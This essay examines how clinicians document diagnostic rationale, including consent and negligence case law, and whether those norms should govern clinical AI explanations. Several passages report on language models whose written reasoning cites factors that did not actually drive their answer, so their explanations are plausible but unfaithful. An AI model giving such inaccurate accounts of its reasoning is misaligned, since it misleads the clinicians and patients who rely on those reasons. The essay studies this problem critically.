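# Why clinicians document their diagnostic rationale, and whether the same norms can set a standard for AI reasoning

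## What a diagnostic rationale is and who reads it

A diagnostic rationale is a clinician's explanation of a diagnosis: the findings they relied on, the alternatives they considered and why they set those alternatives aside. Doctors, nurses and other clinicians write it in the patient's medical record, often in only a few lines. Patients may use it to decide on treatment, colleagues to take over care, courts to judge the decision years later, and insurers to check the bill.

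Clinical AI systems use machine learning to suggest or make diagnoses and other clinical judgments, and they now also give reasons of a kind. Some mark the part of an image that influenced their output, and others write paragraphs that read like a doctor's notes. Whether the norms for clinicians' reasons should apply to this output depends on what those norms are for.

### The clinical note

Most clinicians learn to write SOAP notes, which have four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. The subjective part records what the patient reports, and the objective part records what the clinician observes or measures, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. In an example from StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, stomach pain is subjective, while tenderness when the clinician presses on the abdomen is objective.

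The rationale appears mainly in the assessment, where the clinician combines the two kinds of evidence into a diagnosis. Its core is the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. StatPearls tells clinicians to rank the list from most to least likely, to include less likely conditions that could harm the patient, and to write down "the thought process behind this list". The University of Washington's *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, a teaching text, calls for at least two or three reasonable possibilities for any acute problem. Part of the rationale also belongs in the plan, where the clinician should state why each test is necessary and, ideally, what will follow from a positive or negative result.

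In practice, notes may cover the alternatives in less detail than the favoured diagnosis. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* (Takeuchi, Okuhara and Hatakeyama, 2025) examined first-visit records from a Japanese university hospital, 248 for dizziness and 616 for headache. It found many words that pointed towards the diagnosis the doctor eventually registered, but few of the terms doctors commonly use to narrow a differential, such as chest pain or breathlessness. The paper suggests that specialists who see referred patients may leave out what seems obvious to them. The study's method may also have hidden some of these terms, since it kept only words that were clearly more frequent in one diagnostic group than in the other.

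### Weed's problem-oriented record

The modern form of the note goes back to the American physician Lawrence Weed. Hospitals used to group record entries by source, keeping nurses' notes, physicians' notes and laboratory reports separate. In *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)*, Weed (1968) called for "a more organized approach to the medical record" and proposed organizing entries around the patient's problems.

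Froom (1977), in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care*, describes the system's four components: a defined set of background data, a numbered list of problems, a plan for each problem, and progress notes written under the same numbers, each in the four SOAP parts. The clinician may name a problem only as specifically as the evidence allows, so a patient with a suspected ulcer has "abdominal pain" on the list until an endoscopy shows the ulcer. The clinician should record the suspicion, and the reasons for it, in the assessment.

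Weed cared about writing the record as much as filing it. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) recounts that he wanted the record to make students do "the labor of organizing" their thoughts, and to serve as lasting communication between physicians and the rest of the care team.

Medical schools adopted the system quickly, and by 1972 a survey found that 82 percent of them taught it. Froom, who liked the system, thought this extraordinary because almost nobody had tested it. He knew of two comparisons with traditional records. In one hospital, the care of anaemia was much the same before and after the switch, though the second measurement came only four months after it. In the other study, readers were no faster or more accurate at answering ten factual questions from the new records. The profession thus adopted its standard format for showing clinical reasoning because it seemed logical,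 without evidence that patients did better under it.

### A worked case

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a sharp pain in the right side of her chest that began the day after she moved some furniture. The most likely cause is a strained muscle, but it could also be a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. Based on her history and examination, the doctor puts the chance of a clot at 15 percent and orders a D-dimer test, which measures a fragment the body releases as it breaks down clots.

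If the test has a sensitivity of 95 percent (it is positive in 95 of every 100 people with a clot) and a specificity of 40 percent (it is negative in 40 of every 100 people without one), the results among 2,000 patients like this one would be as follows.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive D-dimer | 285 | 1,020 | 1,305 |
| Negative D-dimer | 15 | 680 | 695 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

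The woman's test is negative, which puts her among the 695. Fifteen of them have a clot, and 15 divided by 695 is 2.16 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

(0.15 × 0.05) ÷ (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.3475 ≈ 0.0216

A positive D-dimer would have raised her chance to only about 22 percent (285 out of 1,305), which is why doctors follow a positive result with a scan before making a diagnosis.

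It is unclear whether the woman's risk of about 2 percent is low enough to send her home. Creager and colleagues (2026), in the pulmonary embolism guideline of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other societies, give 2 percent as the accepted failure rate for methods of ruling out a clot, and her risk is slightly higher. Yet they also advise that a D-dimer below the threshold effectively excludes a clot in any adult whose chance beforehand was under 50 percent. The two statements are consistent if the test is more accurate than the case assumes. *Current Challenges in Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* lists a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 45 percent, which would lower her risk to 0.4 percent. But Crawford, Andras and colleagues, in *D-dimer test for excluding the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, found sensitivities from 80 to 100 percent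 across four studies. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments*, a retrospective study of 1,316 patients, reports a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, which would leave her with a risk of about 5 percent if the specificity is still 40 percent.

The starting estimate matters just as much. If the doctor had put the chance at 40 percent, the same negative test would have left it near 8 percent. Nobody else can know which estimate the doctor started with unless the doctor writes it down.

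Here is one note the doctor might write:

> Muscular chest pain. Ibuprofen. Return if worse.

And here is another:

> Sharp right-sided chest pain for one day, worse on breathing in, after moving furniture. Tender over the ribs. Takes a combined contraceptive pill. Pulse 104, oxygen saturation 98%, no fever, chest clear, legs normal. No previous clot, recent surgery or cancer. Most likely a muscle strain. Pneumonia unlikely without fever, cough or chest signs. Pulmonary embolism less likely but dangerous. Wells score 1.5 (low), but I estimate 15% given the pill and the pulse. Tenderness does not exclude it. D-dimer negative, so risk now about 2%. Discussed a CT scan, including the radiation; she prefers to go home. Advised to return at once if breathless, faint or coughing blood.

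Both notes end in the same diagnosis and treatment, and both may be right. Only the longer note shows that the doctor considered a clot and why the doctor decided against it. The Wells score is a points system for the likelihood of a clot, and the woman gets 1.5 points for a pulse above 100. The remark about tenderness matters too, because pain on pressing the chest tempts doctors to stop at a muscular cause. A summary in the journal *Thorax* is titled *Chest wall tenderness does not exclude pulmonary embolism*.

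Notes like the short one turn up in disputes. The MDU, a British organisation that assists doctors facing complaints and negligence claims, reviewed 108 cases from 2010 to 2015 in which someone alleged a late diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. In 12 of them the doctor had diagnosed musculoskeletal pain, and five of those 12 had recorded chest wall tenderness. In 39 of the 108 cases, the notes contained evidence that the doctor had considered risk factors for a clot, but none contained a Wells score. All of these cases went wrong and drew a challenge, so they can't be used to determine how often a short note accompanies a missed clot, or whether fuller notes would have prevented any of the misses. The MDU's reviewing chest physician claims only that a recorded score and risk factors would have made it easier to answer the charge of not having considered a clot.

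### Four readers

The patient needs enough information, from the note or a conversation that covers the same ground, to accept or refuse what the doctor proposes. Informed consent law addresses this need. A court needs to see what the doctor knew and considered at the time, so that it can compare the decision with what negligence law expects of a competent clinician. The next clinician needs the findings and the discarded alternatives in a form they can check and revise. If the woman returns tomorrow with a pulse of 125, a colleague can then see that the estimate of 15 percent no longer holds. The payer needs grounds for the charge. *Problem-oriented documentation* reports that US Medicare's 2021 rule changes shifted those grounds from counts of examination items towards the medical complexity of the problem.

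*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the note's own writer to the list of readers. It puts "reminder to self" first among the note's purposes, ahead of communication with colleagues, legal and administrative uses, and patient education.

The same text does not serve all these readers equally well. According to Wise, Weed's writings on the record never directly mention patients reading it. Since April 2021, a federal rule has given American patients quick access to their notes, and some doctors have changed what they write. Wise cites a large survey in which 21 percent of specialists and 26 percent of primary care providers said they had changed how they document differentials, and 22 percent of the physicians thought sharing had made their notes less valuable to other clinicians. These are doctors' own reports, and nobody compared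 the notes themselves. The case above shows why a doctor might worry about sharing notes, since "Pulmonary embolism less likely but dangerous" is useful to a colleague but may frighten the patient.

The payer's requirements can also make the note differ from what the doctor believes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that there is no diagnostic code for "I don't know". A doctor who is unsure may have to enter a provisional diagnosis and can record the uncertainty only in the free text.

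### Two kinds of AI output

An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest CT scan, and returns a category, such as "clot", or a probability, such as 0.82. Many such systems can add a heat map, a layer of colour over the scan that is brightest over the pixels that most influenced the score, as estimated by the method that generated the map. This is a post hoc explanation, meaning that the software first produces an output and then an account of that particular output. The map can help a radiologist see where to look, but it contains no differential diagnosis and does not show why the bright patch should be a clot rather than an artefact of the scan.

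Given a description of the woman's symptoms and test results, a language model can produce something very close to the longer note, with the alternatives, the Wells score and the arithmetic. Researchers call this written reasoning chain-of-thought when it comes before the answer, but it can also come after. It has all the parts of a diagnostic rationale, so it is the natural output to compare with a clinician's note, and also the one that could most easily mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer.

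To explain an output is to give an account of how it came about, while to justify it is to give grounds for believing it correct. What explains an output may differ from what justifies it, in both people and machines. Suppose that the doctor settled on a muscle strain as soon as the woman mentioned the furniture, and ordered the D-dimer out of habit. The furniture then explains the diagnosis, but the negative test is the main justification for it. Similarly, a classifier might give a scan a high score because it came from a scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. That would explain the score but give a doctor very little reason to believe that this patient has a clot. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) raises the related concern that AI systems that rest largely on statistical associations can offer only limited causal understanding, which clinicians need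 to decide on an intervention.

A result can also be justified without being explained. Doctors rely on the D-dimer test because studies have measured how often it errs, although no individual result comes with reasons. Such studies are a form of validation, which means testing a system's accuracy or its effect on patients without considering how it explains itself.

The other distinction concerns the explanation alone. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led to the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Roughly, the stated steps must have affected the answer, and the text must disclose every critical cause. An explanation can meet this standard without being a line-by-line transcript of the model's internal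 computation.

Readers cannot tell from a rationale alone whether each step affected the conclusion. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) opens with a doctor reviewing the numbered steps of an AI diagnosis, one of which cites a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The step looks like medical reasoning, but to find out whether it affected the diagnosis, someone has to delete it and see whether the model still gives the same answer.

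*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports a test of this kind. In one case a model cited, among other things, heart anomalies, low parathyroid function, the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, unusual physical features from birth and the mother's substance use. Of these five, only the first three drove the answer. A doctor could have written all five, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones had mattered. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) stresses that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so a correct diagnosis does not settle which reasons mattered either.

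Readers of a clinician's note need different things from it. A patient deciding about a scan may be well served by a sound justification, even if it doesn't reflect how the doctor actually reached the decision. A colleague who suspects that the doctor settled on the furniture as the cause too early needs a faithful explanation of the doctor's thinking. A payer may ask for neither. Which of these needs, if any, should an AI's reasoning have to meet?

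## The patient's claim to reasons: informed consent

Under informed consent law, a doctor who doesn't give a patient the information she needs to decide about her care can owe damages even if the treatment was sound. How much of the diagnostic rationale a patient is entitled to depends on which of two tests a court applies, and on whether consent law covers diagnosis at all, since judges developed both tests for treatment decisions.

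### The two tests

Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI when the surgeon William Spence operated on his spine in 1959 to treat pain between his shoulder blades. His mother asked Spence whether the operation was serious, and he replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence later testified that about 1 percent of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. By Canterbury's account, Spence never mentioned this risk. Spence told the court that mentioning it was bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

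Most American courts that had ruled on such claims judged the doctor by what other doctors customarily disclosed, a form of the reasonable-physician test. The D.C. Circuit rejected this test in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). It doubted that any real custom existed, given how much patients differ, and objected that the test let doctors decide how much patients had a right to know. The court adopted the reasonable-patient test. Under this test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely find it significant when deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also disclose the alternatives and the likely results of leaving the condition untreated. Probability and severity are considered together, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may require disclosure. The court left a jury to decide whether a 1 percent risk required disclosure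 in Canterbury's case.

A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, and may withhold information that would itself harm a patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. A patient who sues must show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted much the same test. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her, and testified that diabetic women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby suffered injuries that a caesarean would have prevented, and the court held that McLellan should have disclosed the risk.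 British doctors must now also disclose any risk that they know, or should know, would matter to the particular patient, even if most people would ignore it.

The judgment in *Montgomery* also comes close to giving patients a right to reasons. The doctor must make sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each option, then explain why she considers one medically preferable. This duty to justify her advice doesn't oblige the doctor to recount how she came to hold her view, and she can't fulfil it by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

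### Whether the duty reaches the diagnosis

Canterbury and Mrs Montgomery both complained about a procedure that their doctors had recommended. The woman with chest pain is in a different position, because her doctor proposes almost nothing and she may want to know why the doctor thinks she has no clot. The judges in *Montgomery* separated the two kinds of question. They held that working out which investigations and treatments are possible is a matter of professional skill, but that the patient's right to decide governs what the doctor must then discuss with her.

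The UK Supreme Court, in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), drew that line more firmly. A cardiologist saw a 39-year-old man admitted to hospital with chest pain. He was no longer in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, so she decided against anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home three days later and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

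The court disagreed, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view that the drugs were not a reasonable option for him. This is the professional test that English courts take from *Bolam*, a 1957 negligence case. The judges gave the example of a doctor who can think of ten treatments and reasonably rules out six. She must tell the patient about the other four, with the risks and benefits of each. She need not mention the six or explain why she ruled them out, although a good clinical note would record those reasons.

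Wisconsin's courts went much further. In June 2003 Thomas Jandre was drinking coffee when it began to come out of his nose. He drooled and slurred his speech, the left side of his face drooped, and for about 20 minutes he felt dizzy and weak in the legs. Therese Bullis, the emergency doctor who saw him, considered Bell's palsy (an inflammation of the facial nerve), strokes, tumours and several rarer conditions. A CT scan ruled out bleeding in the brain. To rule out a blocked artery, she listened to his neck with a stethoscope. At the trial she called this a "very, very poor" test, since a severely blocked artery can be as silent as a clear one. She did not order an ultrasound, which was available at the hospital and is more reliable. She diagnosed Bell's palsy and sent him home. Eleven days later he had a major stroke, and an ultrasound then showed that one of his neck arteries was 95 percent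 blocked.

The jury decided that Bullis had not been negligent in her diagnosis but had been negligent in what she told Jandre, and it awarded him and his wife about $2 million. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Jandre v. Wisconsin Injured Patients & Families Compensation Fund* (2012). According to the lead opinion, the two findings are consistent because the law judges a diagnosis by what a reasonable doctor would do and disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know. The jury could accept that a reasonable doctor might rely on the stethoscope and still find that a reasonable patient might well want to hear about a harmless test that could settle the matter.

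The opinion lists what Bullis did not tell Jandre: that his symptoms were unusual for Bell's palsy, that they also fitted a stroke, that her way of ruling out a stroke was poor, that a better test, an ultrasound, existed, and that a minor stroke often comes before a major one. Most of this is diagnostic rationale, including its weakest step, how she ruled out a stroke. Jandre complained that he had no grounds to doubt her conclusion and so no chance to ask for the ultrasound, not that she had misreported her thinking.

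Bullis's insurer argued that if doctors must discuss conditions they have considered and rejected, they will stop making differential diagnoses. The justices replied that the duty to inform depends on the patient's condition and on what the doctor knew or should have known. The duty is therefore the same whether or not the doctor listed stroke as a possibility.

Another Wisconsin jury split its verdict in the same way. *Emergency Physicians*, an article on the consent standard, describes the case of Ms. Mayo, who left an emergency department with advice to see her gynaecologist about fibroids. Nobody had told her about another diagnosis or that antibiotics were available to treat it. She had sepsis, and later lost parts of all four limbs. The jury found that the two clinicians who saw her had not been negligent in her care but had failed to inform her properly.

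But the reasoning in *Jandre* never had firm support. Only three justices signed the lead opinion, and a fourth voted to uphold the verdict without joining it. According to Cook's *Supreme Court Issues Split Decision Expanding Liability of Physicians*, the dissent found no breach of the consent statute because Bullis had informed Jandre about the treatment and procedures she actually used. Other states were divided. A Colorado appeals court held in 2008 that doctors do not have to tell patients about tests they consider unnecessary or the risk of a diagnostic error, because ordinary negligence law covers such mistakes. In 1979, Washington's courts had allowed a consent claim against a doctor who blamed a patient's contact lenses for an eye problem without mentioning glaucoma or the inexpensive tests for it.

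The woman with chest pain would have had an arguable case under *Jandre*. The justices relied on an earlier decision in which a 1 to 3 percent chance of bleeding inside the skull was enough to require disclosure, and her chance of a clot is about 2 percent. But a D-dimer test is far better at ruling out a clot than a stethoscope is at ruling out a blocked artery, and a CT scan would expose her to radiation, so a jury could have decided for either side.

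The Wisconsin Legislature soon replaced the reasonable-patient test with a reasonable-physician test in *2013 Wisconsin Act 111* (2013). The act also removed any duty to discuss alternative treatments for a condition that the doctor "has not included in his or her diagnosis" at the time. *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients*, a memo from the legislature's staff (Karls-Ruplinger, 2014), gives the effective date as December 15, 2013, which was 20 months after *Jandre*.

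A Wisconsin doctor who now sends the woman home with a diagnosis of muscle strain probably has no duty to tell her about a possible clot. Some doubt remains because the Act does not define "diagnosis". If a condition on a written differential counts as part of the diagnosis, a fuller note widens the doctor's duty to disclose, creating the incentive Bullis's insurer warned about.

In both countries, patients have a much stronger claim to the reasons for a recommended treatment than to the reasons for a diagnosis.

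### What patients want in their notes

American patients can now read their notes, which contain much of what consent law doesn't oblige a doctor to tell them. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, Vanka, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors should write for these readers. They ran four online focus groups with 27 people: eight patients used to reading their notes, five doctors used to sharing notes with patients, seven medical educators and seven trainee doctors.

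Most of the ten guidelines that came out of these discussions concern tone and accuracy, such as avoiding abbreviations and checking a patient's history before copying it forward. The guideline most relevant to reasoning is "Say what you write and write what you say". All the patients wanted the note to match the conversation. One thought a note should not contain anything the doctor had not discussed, such as a terminal diagnosis. Another had recently used a note to correct a pharmacist who was about to supply the wrong medicine. The patients were less sure how much detail they wanted. Several said a full account helps them manage their care, but they also suggested that a doctor might sometimes record only that a "challenging topic" had come up.

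The differential diagnosis was a particular problem for the doctors. One pointed out that trainees learn to write it out in full, so a patient with what looks like pneumonia might read that she could have lung cancer before anyone has raised it with her. The official advice is to write down only what the doctor has discussed with the patient, but this doctor called the matter "more complicated than that". The educators suggested warning patients that some notes include unlikely possibilities. Another doctor writes the assessment in the first person ("I think it's unlikely, but maybe cancer") to show that it is an opinion.

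Eight patients, all experienced at reading their own notes, can't show what patients in general want. The questions were also mostly about wording, so nobody asked them directly whether they wanted the doctor's reasons. Still, they mainly wanted a record of reasons they had already heard, and access to a note can't give them that if the doctor never gave the reasons aloud.

### Whether patients should hear an AI's reasons

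The case for giving patients an AI's reasons is strongest where the doctor's advice depends on the AI. Suppose a system recommends against a CT scan, and the doctor agrees because the system is usually right. The doctor can tell the patient that much, but can't say which of the patient's findings made the difference, or how the system weighed the radiation from a scan against the danger of a missed clot. The weighing of risks matters more for consent. If the system reports a 2 percent chance of a clot, the patient can decide whether that risk is tolerable. But if it reports only "no scan needed", someone has already made that trade-off for the patient, and the doctor can't explain it.

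Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that consent law already requires some explanation. They compare AI with an MRI scan, where the patient need not know every detail of how the machine works, but the doctor must explain the core principles and especially the risks. They think doctors cannot do even this much for an opaque system, so they propose that the doctor should at least explain what the system takes as input, what it does, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. The doctor would tell the woman that a program had used her symptoms and test results to estimate her risk of a clot, and that its developers had trained it on earlier patients' records.

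That would not tell her why the program gave her a low score. Amann and colleagues distinguish understanding how a system works in general from knowing which features mattered in one prediction. They expect riskier uses to need the second kind of explanation as well, and they believe that AI systems can usually provide it. Where a system can't, they accept good performance as sufficient. This exception could be large. They acknowledge that explanations added to an opaque system only approximate its workings, and if the approximations are poor, the systems that are hardest to explain would be exempt from the requirement.

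Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, treat informed consent as a model for AI explanation. They argue that explaining a decision to someone recognises her as able to deliberate about it, even if she has few options, which is a reason to explain even when doing so won't change any decision. They also draw on the history of consent to advise that explanations should suit the listener instead of covering everything, and that people should get them routinely, not only when something has gone wrong. A doctor who followed this advice would tell the woman that software had helped to estimate her risk, describe what it took into account in terms she could follow, and invite questions, even though the result was reassuring.

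Menon and colleagues also acknowledge how consent has gone wrong. All of them had filled in a multi-page form at the dentist's without reading it. Institutions have come to use such forms to protect themselves against lawsuits, and developers could do the same with AI explanations. In one study they cite, it was easy to write poor explanations that technically complied with a policy. They therefore advise policymakers to require evidence that users understand the explanations.

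Such evidence would show whether an explanation is readable, but not whether it is true. The team itself traces the duty to inform patients to an older duty to tell them the truth. A clear and considerate explanation that cites factors the system never used would violate that older duty, and the patient would be unable to tell. Doctors can also fall short here, since Menon and colleagues accept that a doctor's explanation may be partly constructed afterwards to fit the decision.

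Existing American law may require much less than either of these proposals. Amann and colleagues report that the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen examined the question in 2020 and found no clear answer on how much doctors must disclose about AI's part in a decision. A doctor could therefore tell the woman that her risk was low without mentioning the software and not clearly break any rule.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, proposes a narrow rule that doctors must tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. The argument builds on *Canterbury*. Courts already consider it relevant to consent if a different surgeon operated, a trainee took part or an outside service read the scan, and Rodriguez sees reliance on AI as the same kind of fact. Doctors would not have to give a technical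 explanation, and patients would not gain a veto over AI or a right to purely human care. The woman's doctor might tell her, "A computer program helped to estimate your risk, and I relied on it."

Doctors could easily comply with this rule, and patients would no longer be unaware of the software. But the woman would still not know why her risk was low. If she asked how far to trust the program, the doctor would need its error rate or its reasons, and the rule requires neither.

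It may also be unclear which doctor should inform the patient, since a radiologist who relies on AI may never meet them. Wisconsin's statute puts the duty to inform on any "physician who treats a patient". The law firm Hall Render, in its commentary *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2025), interprets the court's decision in *Hubbard v. Neuman* as suggesting that this could include a doctor who did not perform the treatment at issue. The decision doesn't settle whether the duty also applies to a doctor who only read a scan.

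### Statutory rights to an explanation

Some legislatures have directly created a right to an explanation. France gave people a right to know and challenge the logic of automated processing in 1978. Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati (2025), in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, examine a recent example, Quebec's Law 5 on health information, which was already in force when they wrote. When a health body makes a decision "based exclusively on automated processing", it must tell the patient so. If she asks, it must also give her "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". She can then put her case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

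The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of two relevant European Union laws, has applied since May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached. As with the Quebec law, this entitlement applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such limit. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from August 2, 2026. However, it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These include the triage of emergency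 patients, but most diagnostic software falls outside Article 86 because it counts as high-risk under a separate provision for regulated products such as medical devices.

Noë and colleagues object that doctors cannot supply what such laws require. A doctor who agrees with an AI's diagnosis can give the medical grounds for it, but she did not train the system and will rarely know which parameters produced the output. They add that even the manufacturer won't fully understand a system unless it is "locked", meaning it no longer learns from new data. This last point is doubtful, because a neural network that has stopped learning can be just as hard to interpret as one that is still learning.

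The main objection is sound, but it applies to some of these laws more than others. Quebec's "factors and parameters" are facts about the software, which a doctor can only relay. The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 are closer to what a doctor already explains when she justifies her advice. Noë and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation must be either an empty gesture or an excessive burden on doctors, with "no middle ground", but they describe one themselves, in which the system or its manufacturer provides an explanation that the doctor can build on. They would require that explanation to be accurate, or faithful, as well as understandable.

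For now the question seldom arises in Quebec, because a doctor usually takes part in the decision. Noë and colleagues point out that if courts read "exclusively" literally, the law does not cover diagnostic aids and triage tools whose output a human reviews. The patient then has only the ordinary claim to reasons from the doctor, who might mention the AI much as they would mention a blood test, without explaining how it works.

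A European case suggests that courts may not read such words literally. In December 2023 the EU's highest court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right, although a lender would make the final choice. An adviser to the court had argued that the score largely determined what the lender did. By the same logic, a radiologist who routinely approves the software's reading might not count as having made the decision. To stay clearly outside the law, she would have to read each scan herself before looking at the software's result. She could then give the patient her own reasons, but the software would no longer save her time.

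## The court's demand for defensible reasons: the standard of care

Suppose the woman with chest pain goes home and collapses two days later from a clot that the D-dimer test missed. If she sues her doctor for negligence, she has to show that sending her home fell below the standard of care, not just that the diagnosis was wrong. The doctor has to defend the decision with reasons that other doctors would accept. Much of the evidence on both sides will come from the note.

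### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove three things. The doctor must have owed her a duty of care, which nobody will dispute once the doctor has examined her. The doctor must have breached that duty by giving worse care than the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances. The breach must also have caused her harm. For example, a doctor who carelessly decides not to order a scan for a blood clot is not liable if the clot formed only after the patient left the hospital, because the scan would have shown nothing. In England, the patient must persuade the judge that breach and causation are each more likely than not.

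The standard of care is objective. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession. They make no allowance for inexperience, but they hold a doctor to any special knowledge she has.

To decide what a reasonable person would have done, courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it and the usefulness of the activity that caused it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the core of this comparison as a formula. A person is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. English courts don't use the formula, but Berz thinks it makes explicit a comparison they already perform.

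After her negative D-dimer, the woman's P is about 0.0216. Assuming a CT scan would have found any clot in time, the doctor should have ordered one if a missed clot is more than about 46 times as bad (1 ÷ 0.0216) as the scan's radiation, cost and false alarms. If the doctor had started from an estimate of 40 percent, the remaining risk would have been near 8 percent, and a missed clot would need to be only about 13 times as bad to justify the scan. No court would do this calculation, because nobody can measure the two harms on one scale, but it shows why a court, like a colleague, needs to know which estimate the doctor started with.

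### Bolam and Bolitho

Judges rarely know enough medicine to assess a doctor's care themselves, so English courts rely on the profession. The patient in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraint, and the convulsions severely injured him. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants. He lost his negligence claim because a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

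The woman's doctor would therefore call experts to testify that responsible emergency doctors send patients like her home after a negative D-dimer. The American cardiology guideline would help, since it accepts a negative test as enough for a patient at her level of risk.

The *Bolam* test makes cases more predictable and limits the influence of a judge's own biases. It also lets a profession set its own standard. But if custom alone decided liability, doctors who kept to an outdated practice would be safe, and doctors who tried something better would risk being held liable whenever it went wrong.

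*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this deference. A doctor failed to come when nurses called her to a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble, and he suffered a cardiac arrest. The hospital accepted that she should have come, but she testified that even then she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his windpipe). The case therefore depended on whether not intubating him would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis. Where the opinion concerns risks and benefits, the experts must have weighed them. The judges found that the opinion in the doctor's favour met this test, and the family lost.

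Courts seldom reject expert opinion as illogical, but Berz cites a case similar to the woman's. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a head injury case, the court found that a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer the patient. The woman's 2 percent chance of a clot in the lung is also a small chance of serious harm. The doctor's experts would have to explain why it did not justify a scan, and their best arguments would be the scan's low yield and the radiation.

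Neither test requires the doctor to have reasoned as her experts do. In *Bolitho*, the doctor never reached the bedside, so the judges examined the reasons for a decision that nobody had made. If the woman's doctor settled on a muscle strain at once and ordered the D-dimer out of habit, the decision to discharge her might still be defensible. Courts mainly ask for a sound justification. They consider how the doctor actually reached the decision when it bears on the facts, such as whether she took a proper history, or on her credibility.

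### The American standard

American malpractice law varies by state, but the usual question is whether the doctor used the care and skill that competent doctors use in similar circumstances. Each side normally calls medical experts, and a jury often has to choose between them. In England, a judge sitting alone makes that choice. Many states also accept that more than one respectable school of thought can exist about a treatment, which gives doctors a defence much like *Bolam*.

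American courts have occasionally overruled the profession more boldly than the judges in *Bolitho*. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma until she had lost much of her sight. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, and nobody suggested that this custom was irrational. The judges weighed a cheap and harmless test against blindness and decided that the profession's standard was too low. Few courts have followed them, so an American doctor's best defence is still evidence that competent colleagues would have done the same.

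### Why the note becomes the main evidence

Both legal systems protect a doctor whose reasonable decision ends badly. In the worked case, 15 of the 695 patients with a negative D-dimer have a clot, and nothing in the findings distinguishes them from the other 680. If a doctor sends all 695 home for the same reasons, and that decision is reasonable for the 680, it is also reasonable for the 15.

The outcome alone can't establish whether the doctor met the standard of care, so the court has to work out what she knew and considered beforehand. By the time of a trial she may not remember the patient, and she has a strong reason to remember the visit favourably. Her note is more credible than her testimony because she wrote it before she knew about the clot or the lawsuit.

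The experts could start from the 15 percent estimate, the Wells score and the negative test if the doctor in the worked case had written the longer note, whereas with the shorter one she would have to say that she always considers a clot in such patients and must have done so here. But a full note protects a doctor only if the reasons in it are good, because it also gives the patient's lawyer more to attack, such as the decision in this case to put the risk at only 15 percent for a woman on the pill.

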